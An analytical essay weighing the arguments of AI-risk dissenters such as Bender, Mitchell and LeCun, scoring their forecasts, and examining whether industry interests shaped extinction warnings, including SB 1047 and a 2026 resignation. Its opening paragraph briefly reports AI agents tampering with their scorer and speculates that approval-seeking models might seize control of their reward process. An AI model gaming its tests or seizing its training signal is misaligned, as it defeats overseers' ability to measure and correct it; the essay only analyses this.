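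Neither the study nor the break-in bears on his first two premises. The drive to dominate may well come from the evolution of social animals, and nothing in the agents' messages suggests that they enjoyed power over anyone. Cheating on a test is also far short of taking over. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model that seeks approval might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the process that grants it, and the ExploitGym agents did try to tamper with their scorer. But to keep such control permanently, a machine would also have to stop people from taking it back, which would require a goal that lasts longer than one test and far more ability than those agents had.

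## Doubts about what AI could do, and how they have fared

A machine that sought power would still need the ability to take it. Emily Bender, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, all dissenters speaking about their own field, gave technical reasons for thinking that language models could do much less than they seemed to.

Some of these doubts imply that a model will fail at a particular task, so anyone can test them by giving a model that task. Such a forecast has failed once a model does what it ruled out. If it has a deadline, it stays open until that date unless a model does the task sooner. A doubt that no performance could count against is not a forecast, so the fact that it has not been disproved is no evidence for it.

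### The parrot and the octopus

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together words according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) The model is trained only on the form of language, the marks on the page, without access to what they refer to. When its answers make sense, they argued, it is because readers are used to text that somebody meant, and supply the meaning themselves.

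The theory behind this comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, normally something outside language. In its main example, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It can manage small talk. But when she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with stock praise, because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help her.

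Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They argued that no pure language model, meaning a system trained only to predict text, could do this sum.

That forecast had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May, had learned only by predicting text, yet it added two-digit numbers correctly every time if the prompt included worked examples, and about three-quarters of the time if it did not.

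Models have since gone far beyond arithmetic. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) calls it perhaps the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Earlier that year, an AI system had produced a computer-checked proof that solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Computer-checked proofs are hard to reconcile with the parrot argument, because a person may read sense into a vague paragraph, but a proof-checking program rejects any step that does not follow.

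Bender could reply that Claude is not a pure language model, since developers now also train models on pictures, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. But she and Koller had allowed that such additions might teach a system meaning. Their examples include photographs and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether another program gives the right output. So their argument either failed or does not apply to the systems people now worry about. Either way, it gives no reason to expect limits on what those systems will be able to do.

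No AI success could disprove one part of Bender and Koller's argument. They considered programs that learn to translate from separate, unlinked collections of text in two languages. They admitted that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested it could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone can say the same about each new success, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "Language models do not understand" may still be true in that sense, but we can no longer infer from it what they can or can't do.

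"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) made better forecasts about people. It warned that readers would take fluent text as evidence of a mind, and that services would use models to write term papers. The following year a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person, and teachers have had to deal with machine-written essays since ChatGPT's release.

### What a test score measures

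Mitchell doubts that passing an exam is good evidence of a model's wider abilities. A person who passes usually has other abilities that go with passing, but a model may have found a shortcut that works only on the exam. Bender and Koller describe an early case in which Google's model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When other researchers added a negated version of each item, BERT did no better than guessing, because it had been relying on particular words that tended to accompany the right answer. *PROST* (2021), a set of questions about how physical objects behave, exposed a similar weakness. Models at the time struggled when the researchers changed the order of the options or inverted the question, neither of which would confuse a person.

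Mitchell also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she called it a fallacy to see success at a narrow task as a first step along a continuum toward general intelligence. LeCun likewise argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, even in people. If people had it, he told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a $30 gadget could not beat them at chess.

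If models get high scores through shortcuts, their scores should collapse on a new test of the same ability. The ARC-AGI puzzles are one way to check this. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved about half of the first version but only 3 percent of the second, which came out in 2025. The third version, a set of small games without instructions, came out in March 2026. People could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 percent.

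Mitchell's argument gave reason to expect both collapses, although the new versions were also harder. Neither lasted long. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent on the second version and 100 percent on the third, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. One would not expect models that lacked some deep capacity for abstraction to close the gap in eight months. But the perfect score came from a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard one. The scores therefore partly reflect the set-up, and Mitchell's warning about how to read results holds.

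Mitchell's forecasts are harder to score, because she rarely attaches a date. The easiest to check is her view at the Munk Debate that AI would not soon replace people across their lives. The best evidence since then comes from METR, which measures the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Williams, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Her forecast therefore looks poor for programming, but it hasn't failed outright, because she set no deadline and it covered much more than programming.

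Her claim that intelligence is not one quantity has held up better. Models that help to prove famous conjectures still make mistakes that a child would not. This unevenness is only partly reassuring, because an AI does not need to be good at everything to break into computers. In 2026, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Uneven abilities would be more of an obstacle in the last steps toward extinction, since an AI that could not run factories or repair power lines would still need people to do that work.

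### LeCun's compounding errors

LeCun's best-known technical argument is mathematical. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and treat what they have already written as the basis for the next one. In a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

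P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model makes one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

The formula is correct if its assumptions are. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a Stanford web page, lists three of them: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from one. The last is the least realistic. Suppose that after a mistake the model has a probability *r* of getting back on track at each later token. In the long run it will be on track a fraction *r*/(*r* + *e*) of the time. If *r* is 5 percent and *e* is still one in a thousand, that is 98 percent, however long the answer gets.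 A model recovers in this way when it rereads its work and writes "wait, that's wrong." Another gap, raised in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* on the forum LessWrong, is that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be true.

Checking answers helps even when a model never recovers from a mistake. If each answer has only a 0.7 percent chance of being correct, a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and a program that can recognise it will pick it out. LeCun himself described this method to Manyika. He said systems that generate many candidates and choose the best are no longer pure language models, and that a computer can check proofs and programs by running them. This largely explains why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and software.

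Even if a model never checks its work or recovers from errors, the formula puts no upper limit on the length of task it can handle. Solving for a success rate of one half gives *n* ≈ 0.69/*e*, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can handle. If *n* is the number of steps in a task, METR's recent trend would mean that the error rate was falling by a factor of between eight and sixteen every year. LeCun's argument does show that long tasks require very low error rates, but he gave no reason why those rates could not keep falling.

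The same slides list what language models were not good at, including reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators. The entry on mathematics is now out of date. So is the entry on tools, since AI agents do much of their work by running programs and searching the web. Another criticism, that the models make factual errors, is still justified.

In May 2023, LeCun predicted that other designs would replace language models within five years. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a set of notes from the lecture, records this as a "bold prediction". The deadline is May 2028, and in December 2026 nearly all the leading systems still write one token at a time. LeCun could say that systems with search and heavy reinforcement learning are different in kind, and his remarks to Manyika suggest he leans toward this view. But if a language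 model with such additions counts as a replacement, the prediction was much less bold than it sounded.

That October LeCun also predicted on Twitter that limited reasoning and planning "will not be fixed" by making the models bigger and training them on more data (LeCun (2023)). The models now reason far better, but their developers changed the training methods as well as the scale, so nobody can say what scale alone would have achieved. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that September LeCun still told a seminar that the models were doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

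### Learning about the world from words

LeCun's other technical doubt is that text leaves out most of what people know. In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun compare language to a narrow bottleneck. They write that language is good at stating relations between separate things and bad at describing how a cloth folds or how to ride a wave. They conclude that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe".

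In the Harvard lecture, LeCun compared the text used to train a language model with what a young child sees. A large language model of the time had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and by his estimate the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times as much as the model's text. On the Lex Fridman Podcast the same month, he concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it. But bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns, because successive moments of sight are nearly identical, while writers usually leave out what the reader can already see.

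His most checkable example comes from an earlier appearance on the same podcast, in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 ordinary chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. That year, Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 a harder puzzle, which *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces. They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 laid the book flat as a base and spread the eggs over it in a grid, so that the laptop could rest on top.

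Handling objects is harder than answering questions about them. In *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), a general-purpose model steered a small robot using single, often blurry pictures from its camera. The model could work out where an object must be after the robot had driven forward and lost sight of it. Told to knock over a toy penguin, it hit the penguin, reversed to see whether it had fallen, and hit it again if it had not. The researchers call their study short and exploratory, and it covered only one model. Others disagree, as the title of *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) shows. Both studies concern models that learned from pictures, so even a complete success would not refute what Browning and LeCun wrote about language alone. It would show that developers could get past the limit without the new design that LeCun thinks necessary.

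LeCun often argues that machines learn much more slowly than people. A 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours, he says, and a 10-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt. Driverless cars have needed millions of miles of practice, so his doubt about how fast machines learn still holds. But it has limited bearing on how dangerous AI could be, because a machine that learns slowly in training can still act quickly afterwards, and its developers can copy what it has learned to every other machine of the same type.

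### Scoring the converts

The converts have made bad forecasts too. Geoffrey Hinton based his November 2016 advice about radiologists on the forecast that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice to hospitals was wrong. He had made the mistake Mitchell warns about, treating a program's score on one part of a job as a measure of the whole job.

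Hinton's 2023 forecasts were more careful. In May he predicted, "without much confidence", that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. Bengio gave the same range with 90 percent confidence. In October Hinton told *60 Minutes* that AI might well reason better than people within five years. None of these forecasts is due before 2028.

| Forecast | Made by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
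| No pure language model can add three and five | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Failed |
| Readers will take fluent text for a sign of a mind | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Correct |
| No model will learn from text that an object moves with its table | LeCun, January 2022 | Failed |
| Autoregressive models will be obsolete in about five years | LeCun, May 2023 | Due 2028, looks unlikely |
| AI will not soon replace people across their lives | Mitchell, June 2023 | No deadline, weakening |
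| More scale will not fix poor reasoning and planning | LeCun, October 2023 | Unclear, since training methods changed too |
| AI will outperform radiologists in five to ten years | Hinton, 2016 | Failed as a forecast about the job |
| AI will surpass people in 5 to 20 years | Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | Open until 2043 |
| AI may well reason better than people in five years | Hinton, October 2023 | Due 2028, on course in mathematics |
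| Language models do not grasp meaning | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Not testable by performance |

The table somewhat favors the converts, because a range of 5 to 20 years is hard to get wrong, whereas a single counterexample disproves "never". People also remember a famous expert's failed forecasts better than the unremarkable ones that came true. Even so, the dissenters' failed forecasts about machines all underestimated what language models would do.

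The forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same error. Williams reports that those with strong records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The tournament's AI experts did little better, giving 8.6 percent. The forecasters with strong records also thought extinction less likely than the experts did. One event can't show that they were wrong about extinction too, but it weakens the case for preferring their estimate because of their records.

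### Where the dissenters stand in 2026

LeCun has changed his view of what the models can do, but not his conclusion. In Seoul on 12 October, 박 reported, he said that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He had listed mathematics among AI's weaknesses two and a half years earlier, and the Riemann proof came a month after he spoke in Seoul. The exceptions are large, since software runs power grids, banks and laboratories, and people use it to build the next AI system.

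He told the Seoul audience that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a superhuman machine cannot suddenly appear and take control. An ability that doubles every few months is gradual in that no single step is enormous, but laws and institutions rarely change that fast. LeCun still thinks something essential is missing. In a lecture that spring, he named world models as the next frontier, according to Brown University (2026), and he told Manyika that reaching human-level AI would take a few more conceptual breakthroughs. He expects that AI will long work for scientists much as a doctoral student works for a supervisor, a description that fits a mathematician who proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude fairly well.

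In a March interview (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*), Mitchell said she was surprised by how fast "this stuff has taken off", though she seems to have meant public interest at least as much as AI's abilities. She did not think language models yet had the kind of world model that people use to deal with new situations. She was frustrated by famous people who describe AI as sentient, devious or scheming, and by politicians who make policy on that basis.

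On one point she sounded more worried than in 2023. She said that many things people had feared long ago had happened. When asked for examples, she named the fears of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who warned in the 1960s and 1970s that people would trust machines too much and hand control to them in very harmful ways. At the Munk Debate she had said she did not believe in a gradual handover of decisions. She has not said that such a handover could lead to extinction, and Weizenbaum worried more about human folly than about machines seeking power. But his worry is close to the gradual loss of control that Max Tegmark described before that debate.

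The others have not changed their views. Andrew Ng was still calling the warnings science fiction in September, and Michael Jordan says much the same of superintelligence. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview published in November, Gebru said she keeps having to tell reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". This does not answer people who expect something like one in a few years, since nobody claims that they exist yet. Bender restated her case in *The AI Con*, a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

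None of the prominent dissenters has joined those who changed their minds, and Mitchell's remark about control is the closest any of them has come. Williams, a philosopher who is sceptical himself, has conceded more. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive more slowly and be less powerful than those predicting it expect, but he grants that they are right about the direction. He also says that he knows of no decisive argument for doubt, and that collective decisions should take that into account.

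### How much a wrong forecast matters

Having underestimated AI's capabilities does not make the dissenters wrong about extinction, because most of them had other reasons for doubting it. Suppose someone thought in 2023 that superhuman AI had a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it arrived, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The overall risk would be 0.1 percent. If progress since then raises the first figure to 80 percent, the risk rises to 0.8 percent. That increase is enough to change what a government should spend on the problem, but the risk is still below 1 percent. For it to go much higher, this person would have to raise the second figure, and AI's progress in mathematics has little bearing on that.

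Of the dissenters' cases, Mitchell's has weakened most, because she argued in 2023 that the systems lacked both the ability and the agency to be dangerous. Ng, Cho, Pineau and Jordan made no forecast that has failed in this way. Bender and Gebru object mainly to the attention extinction gets, and they can keep that objection whatever the models do. But they can no longer support it by saying that the machines only parrot text, because an agent can break into a company's computers whether or not it understands language.

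LeCun's main argument, that machines will lack any drive to dominate, does not depend on the limits he saw in language models. But his confidence that people would stay in control depended on a safer design replacing language models before they reached human level. That becomes less likely with every year in which language models improve and nothing replaces them, so his failed forecasts about what they could do weaken his reason for expecting people to stay in control.

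LeCun's track record on language models is poor, and a track record is among the better guides a layperson has to judgments that nobody can check. It should lower confidence in his forecasts about what these systems will do next. It is much weaker evidence against his view that engineers will act sensibly. Similarly, Hinton's mistake about radiologists came from knowing little about hospitals, so it reflects more on his grasp of institutions than on his grasp of neural networks.

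## Whether industry shaped the warnings

Several dissenters explain the warnings by asking who profits from them. They argue that AI companies gain when people believe AI could end the world, because the belief attracts investors and can lead to laws that smaller competitors can't afford to obey. The argument usually combines three claims:

1. Companies promote fear of extinction to get publicity or favourable rules.
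2. Hinton, Bengio and other warners got their beliefs from that promotion or from the culture around it.
3. The warnings help large companies, whatever the people who give them intend.

Any of these can be true without the others. A company that sells burglar alarms may exaggerate crime in its advertisements. A police officer who has never seen them may also warn people about burglars, and the company will sell more alarms as a result. The company promotes fear and profits from the officer's warning, but it did not give the officer the idea, and a householder cannot learn from any of this how many burglars there are.

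### The exchange of October 2023

At the end of October 2023, Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source AI models, which anyone can download, run and change. He said lobbyists were using the fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the people who build and share such models. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) notes that he did not name anyone, but that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis were among those who had warned of extinction.

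That weekend Yann LeCun named Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei as "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying", according to the news site Futurism. He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He was gentler with his fellow Turing laureates Hinton and Bengio, telling Hinton that the two were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

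When press reports said that Ng had accused the companies of lying, LeCun replied that he had not used that word himself. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk" but wrong. He thought a superiority complex led them to believe that they could be trusted with AI and the public could not. His position is coherent, since a person can sincerely fear a technology and also want to be one of the few allowed to build it.

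Hinton replied to Ng on X that this "conspiracy theory" did not fit the fact that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that he was not speaking for a company, though it would be stronger evidence if he had given up more by leaving. He was 75 and said it was time to retire. His leaving also doesn't show whether executives who stayed in the industry were promoting fear, as Ng had alleged. Nor does it rebut LeCun, who thought Hinton was helping the companies but had already granted that he did not mean to.

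Hinton's departure from Google only partly addresses the suspicion that industry shaped his beliefs, because he had worked there for ten years. The timing of his change of mind is stronger evidence against it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk was giving similar warnings by then. Hinton and Bengio did not join them until 2023, eight years later. Both say they changed their minds because the new language models worked so well. People can be mistaken about why they believe something, and the models were heavily publicized, but both men had built neural networks for decades and were well able to judge the models for themselves.

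Ng later offered a psychological explanation in a letter to readers of The Batch (2024). He had seen people begin with mild remarks about danger, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He thought that after a few steps in that direction, they kept going because they wanted to stay consistent with what they had already said. This may well explain why some people's warnings grew stronger, but not why Hinton and Bengio gave up their earlier views, which consistency would have led them to keep. The wish to stay consistent also affects people who have spent years publicly calling the danger ridiculous.

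### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it, is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. A daydream is a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists tested the structure and found that benzene does form a ring, so it no longer matters how he thought of it.

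The source of a warning matters when someone offers their word instead of reasons, because they might have said the same thing if it were false. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with something to sell would warn of a danger 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so someone who thought there was a 2 percent chance that the danger was real should raise their estimate to only about 2.6 percent on hearing the warning. If a researcher with nothing to gain would give the same warning 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, the ratio is 6, and the same listener should raise their estimate to about 11 percent.

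A company's self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. It would suggest safety only if the company were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was.

The extinction statement gave no reasons, so it is fair to ask about its signers' motives. But it would be a fallacy to dismiss Stuart Russell's coffee robot argument or Hinton's point about digital copies because of their motives, since anyone can check those arguments without trusting the person who made them. Ng accepts much of this. In the letter where he listed the motives for spreading fear, he also wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

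### The dissenters' own interests

When LeCun made his accusation, he worked for Meta, which had a commercial reason to oppose limits on open models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that the company wanted its Llama models to become something like Google's Android, a free base that other firms build on while the owner sells services around it. LeCun also used the dispute to promote Meta, writing that at least one big technology company was publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk".

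Meta did not necessarily give Yann LeCun his opinions. The Decoder points out that a researcher of his standing could choose where to work, and that he may have started the open-source strategy himself. He has since left Meta without changing his mind, which is the same kind of evidence Hinton offered about Google. His new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and it will do better if investors accept his view that language models are a dead end. But he proposed an alternative to them in 2022, so he held this view before he started the company.

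Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies, and he has built much of his career on teaching people to use AI, so fear of AI is bad for both his business and his teaching. When he wrote in 2023 that talk of extinction was doing real harm, his main example was high school students who had become apprehensive about AI. They were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, which he identified as an AI Fund company. His statement to the Senate appears on AI Fund's website. In April 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. If fear of extinction makes Anthropic more valuable, Amazon profits from it too, so Ng's opinions can't be inferred from his investments.

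Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute opened in 2021 with about $3.7 million, mostly from charitable foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Ng told the Senate that non-profits have a financial incentive "to create phantoms" and then raise money to fight them. By that reasoning, institutes that study AI's present harms and institutes that study catastrophe both have an incentive to exaggerate the dangers they study. Fortune (2025) reported that Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that studies catastrophe, with $30 million. But Gebru, like Hinton, left Google. She left in 2020 after a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots*, and she says the company fired her. If Hinton's retirement is evidence of sincerity, her dismissal is stronger evidence, because she lost a job she wanted to keep.

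All these people have something to gain from being right, though most of them held their views before that was so. Their interests are a reason not to accept claims that LeCun or Bengio makes without argument, but not a good reason to ignore the arguments they do make.

### Whether fear is good for business

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies are an exception to the rule that a company's warning about its own product is strong evidence. Such warnings normally carry weight because companies rarely volunteer that what they sell could kill people. He compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Tobacco companies created doubt about a harm that was already happening,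 whereas AI companies, he writes, flood the public with warnings about future risks.

Extinction warnings could work as a sales pitch, which Ng summarizes in his 2024 letter: if a technology is powerful enough to destroy the world, it must be worth a lot. But most of the largest technology companies have not used this pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia has been dismissive too. All three companies have made enormous sums from AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like his might harm the world.

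Altman's statements became milder as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct and expected "the best world ever". If fear were mainly a sales technique, he would probably have used it more as he had more to sell. However, sounding dangerous may help a start-up attract its first investors but probably does not help an established company that has to reassure customers and regulators.

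In his September 2026 essay, Gary Marcus wrote that the net effect of a decade of extinction warnings had been to make the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever someone says that AI will kill everyone. He believes that many of the people giving the warnings are sincere. He may be partly right about their effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of worries about dangerous AI, and might not exist without them. But Marcus doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products, and investors have also put billions into Nvidia, whose chief executive ridicules the warnings.

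### California's SB 1047

In 2024 companies had to take a position on a specific bill, California's Senate Bill 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer if its model helped cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

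| Person or company | On extinction in 2023 | On SB 1047 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Signed the extinction statement | Supported it |
| Elon Musk | Signed the pause letter | Supported it |
| Anthropic | Chief executive signed the extinction statement | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| OpenAI | Chief executive signed the extinction statement | Opposed it |
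| Google | Head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement | Opposed it |
| Meta | No leader signed | Opposed it |
| Ng and LeCun | Rejected the warnings | Opposed it |

Ng had told the Senate that large companies wanted burdensome rules so that they could "pull up the ladder". Rules can do this when compliance costs every company about the same. If compliance costs $3 million, a company that spends $1 billion on a model pays an extra 0.3 percent, while a start-up that spends $10 million pays an extra 30 percent. SB 1047 would have exempted such a start-up, so nearly all the cost would have fallen on the large companies. Three of the largest opposed the bill, as did Ng and LeCun, who had accused those companies of wanting regulation.

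The bill's critics had an objection that did not depend on anyone's motives. The Batch argued that a duty to keep a "kill switch" made little sense for a model that other people could download and change. By the time the bill passed, that duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, but a company that published a model could still have faced a lawsuit if somebody made fairly cheap changes to it and caused a catastrophe. If that risk had led Meta to stop publishing Llama, small firms that built on Llama would have lost a free product, and the companies that sell access to closed models would have gained customers. This is the most plausible version of LeCun's point that Hinton and Bengio, who supported the bill, were inadvertently helping big companies. The bill might have had that effect, but OpenAI and Google evidently did not expect to gain from it overall.

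OpenAI's conduct supports a different suspicion. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. The following year his company opposed a much milder state bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. That argument is respectable, but OpenAI had still called for regulation in general and then resisted the bill that was about to pass.

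### Voluntary rules and Anthropic's draft bill

In his October 2026 interview with Cerf, Michael Jordan described companies' calls for regulation as "theater". He said the companies want to look like the good guys, protect themselves while claiming to protect humanity, and have total control over how they are regulated. He also expected a publicly traded company to find the warnings useful in its quarterly calls with shareholders, where it could excuse a missed target by saying it had been busy saving humanity.

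Gebru made a similar charge that week on the news programme *Democracy Now!*, two days after the leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. The programme summarised her view as "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports her argument that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves, so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws.

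Gebru and Ng both call this regulatory capture, but they mean nearly opposite things. Ng thinks companies spread fear to get strict rules that their competitors can't meet, and Gebru thinks they do it to get weak rules, or none, for themselves. Events since 2023 fit her version better. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that investors and company founders in San Francisco are delighted with the government's hands-off approach. But Gebru still has to explain how fear produced that result, since warning that a product might kill everyone would seem to invite more supervision. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had played down the danger, signed the same voluntary standards as Amodei, who had played it up. Companies seem to have got light regulation whether or not they spread fear.

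Two weeks later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the bill, outside evaluators of AI models would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates said Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

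This counts against Ng's account, since a company trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to propose rules so easy to satisfy. But it is also awkward for Anthropic, because by the time anyone could prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it, an argument Amodei knows well. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had already asked why his policy proposals are so timid if he believes the world is close to extreme danger. It said the mismatch made it easy to dismiss him as one more chief executive trying to shape regulation in his favour.

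The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. Amodei may not believe his warnings, or he may believe them but also want his company to win, and so propose what he thinks Congress will pass and Anthropic can accept. His critics include people with interests of their own. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI, says that Anthropic's gloomy claims are an attempt at regulatory capture, according to a reporter interviewed on the public television station TPT. The draft bill doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that Anthropic's proposals are a poor measure of how dangerous its leaders think AI is. Neither a weak bill nor a strong speech is good evidence of the actual danger.

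### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The argument about motives drew much more attention in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent machines that improve themselves. Within days the announcement had more than 150 million views, by X's count.

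In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. Coxon said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers saw the danger but carried on because they thought a rival would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

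In posts that Marcus reproduces, Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, Amodei mostly sided with Coxon but also set out how Anthropic would continue developing AI.

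Ng told Bloomberg TV that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom to get attention and shape regulation, and that it was doing so again. Constantin reports that The Next Web's own inquiries found imitation rather than coordination. Technology workers had copied the form of Coxon's announcement and replaced the line about extinction with absurd ones, so some of the apparent warnings were jokes.

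That finding weakens Ng's claim but doesn't quite refute it. A company can profit from a story that is already spreading without coordinating anything, and Amodei's reply may have been good publicity. But Coxon and Hubinger are unlikely to have been advertising. Coxon said his employers were behaving irresponsibly, and Hubinger told potential customers, investors and regulators that Anthropic had no plan for the central safety problem. A company that only wanted to seem powerful and responsible would have left that out. The simpler conclusion is that they meant it, as Marcus believes, although he thinks they are wrong.

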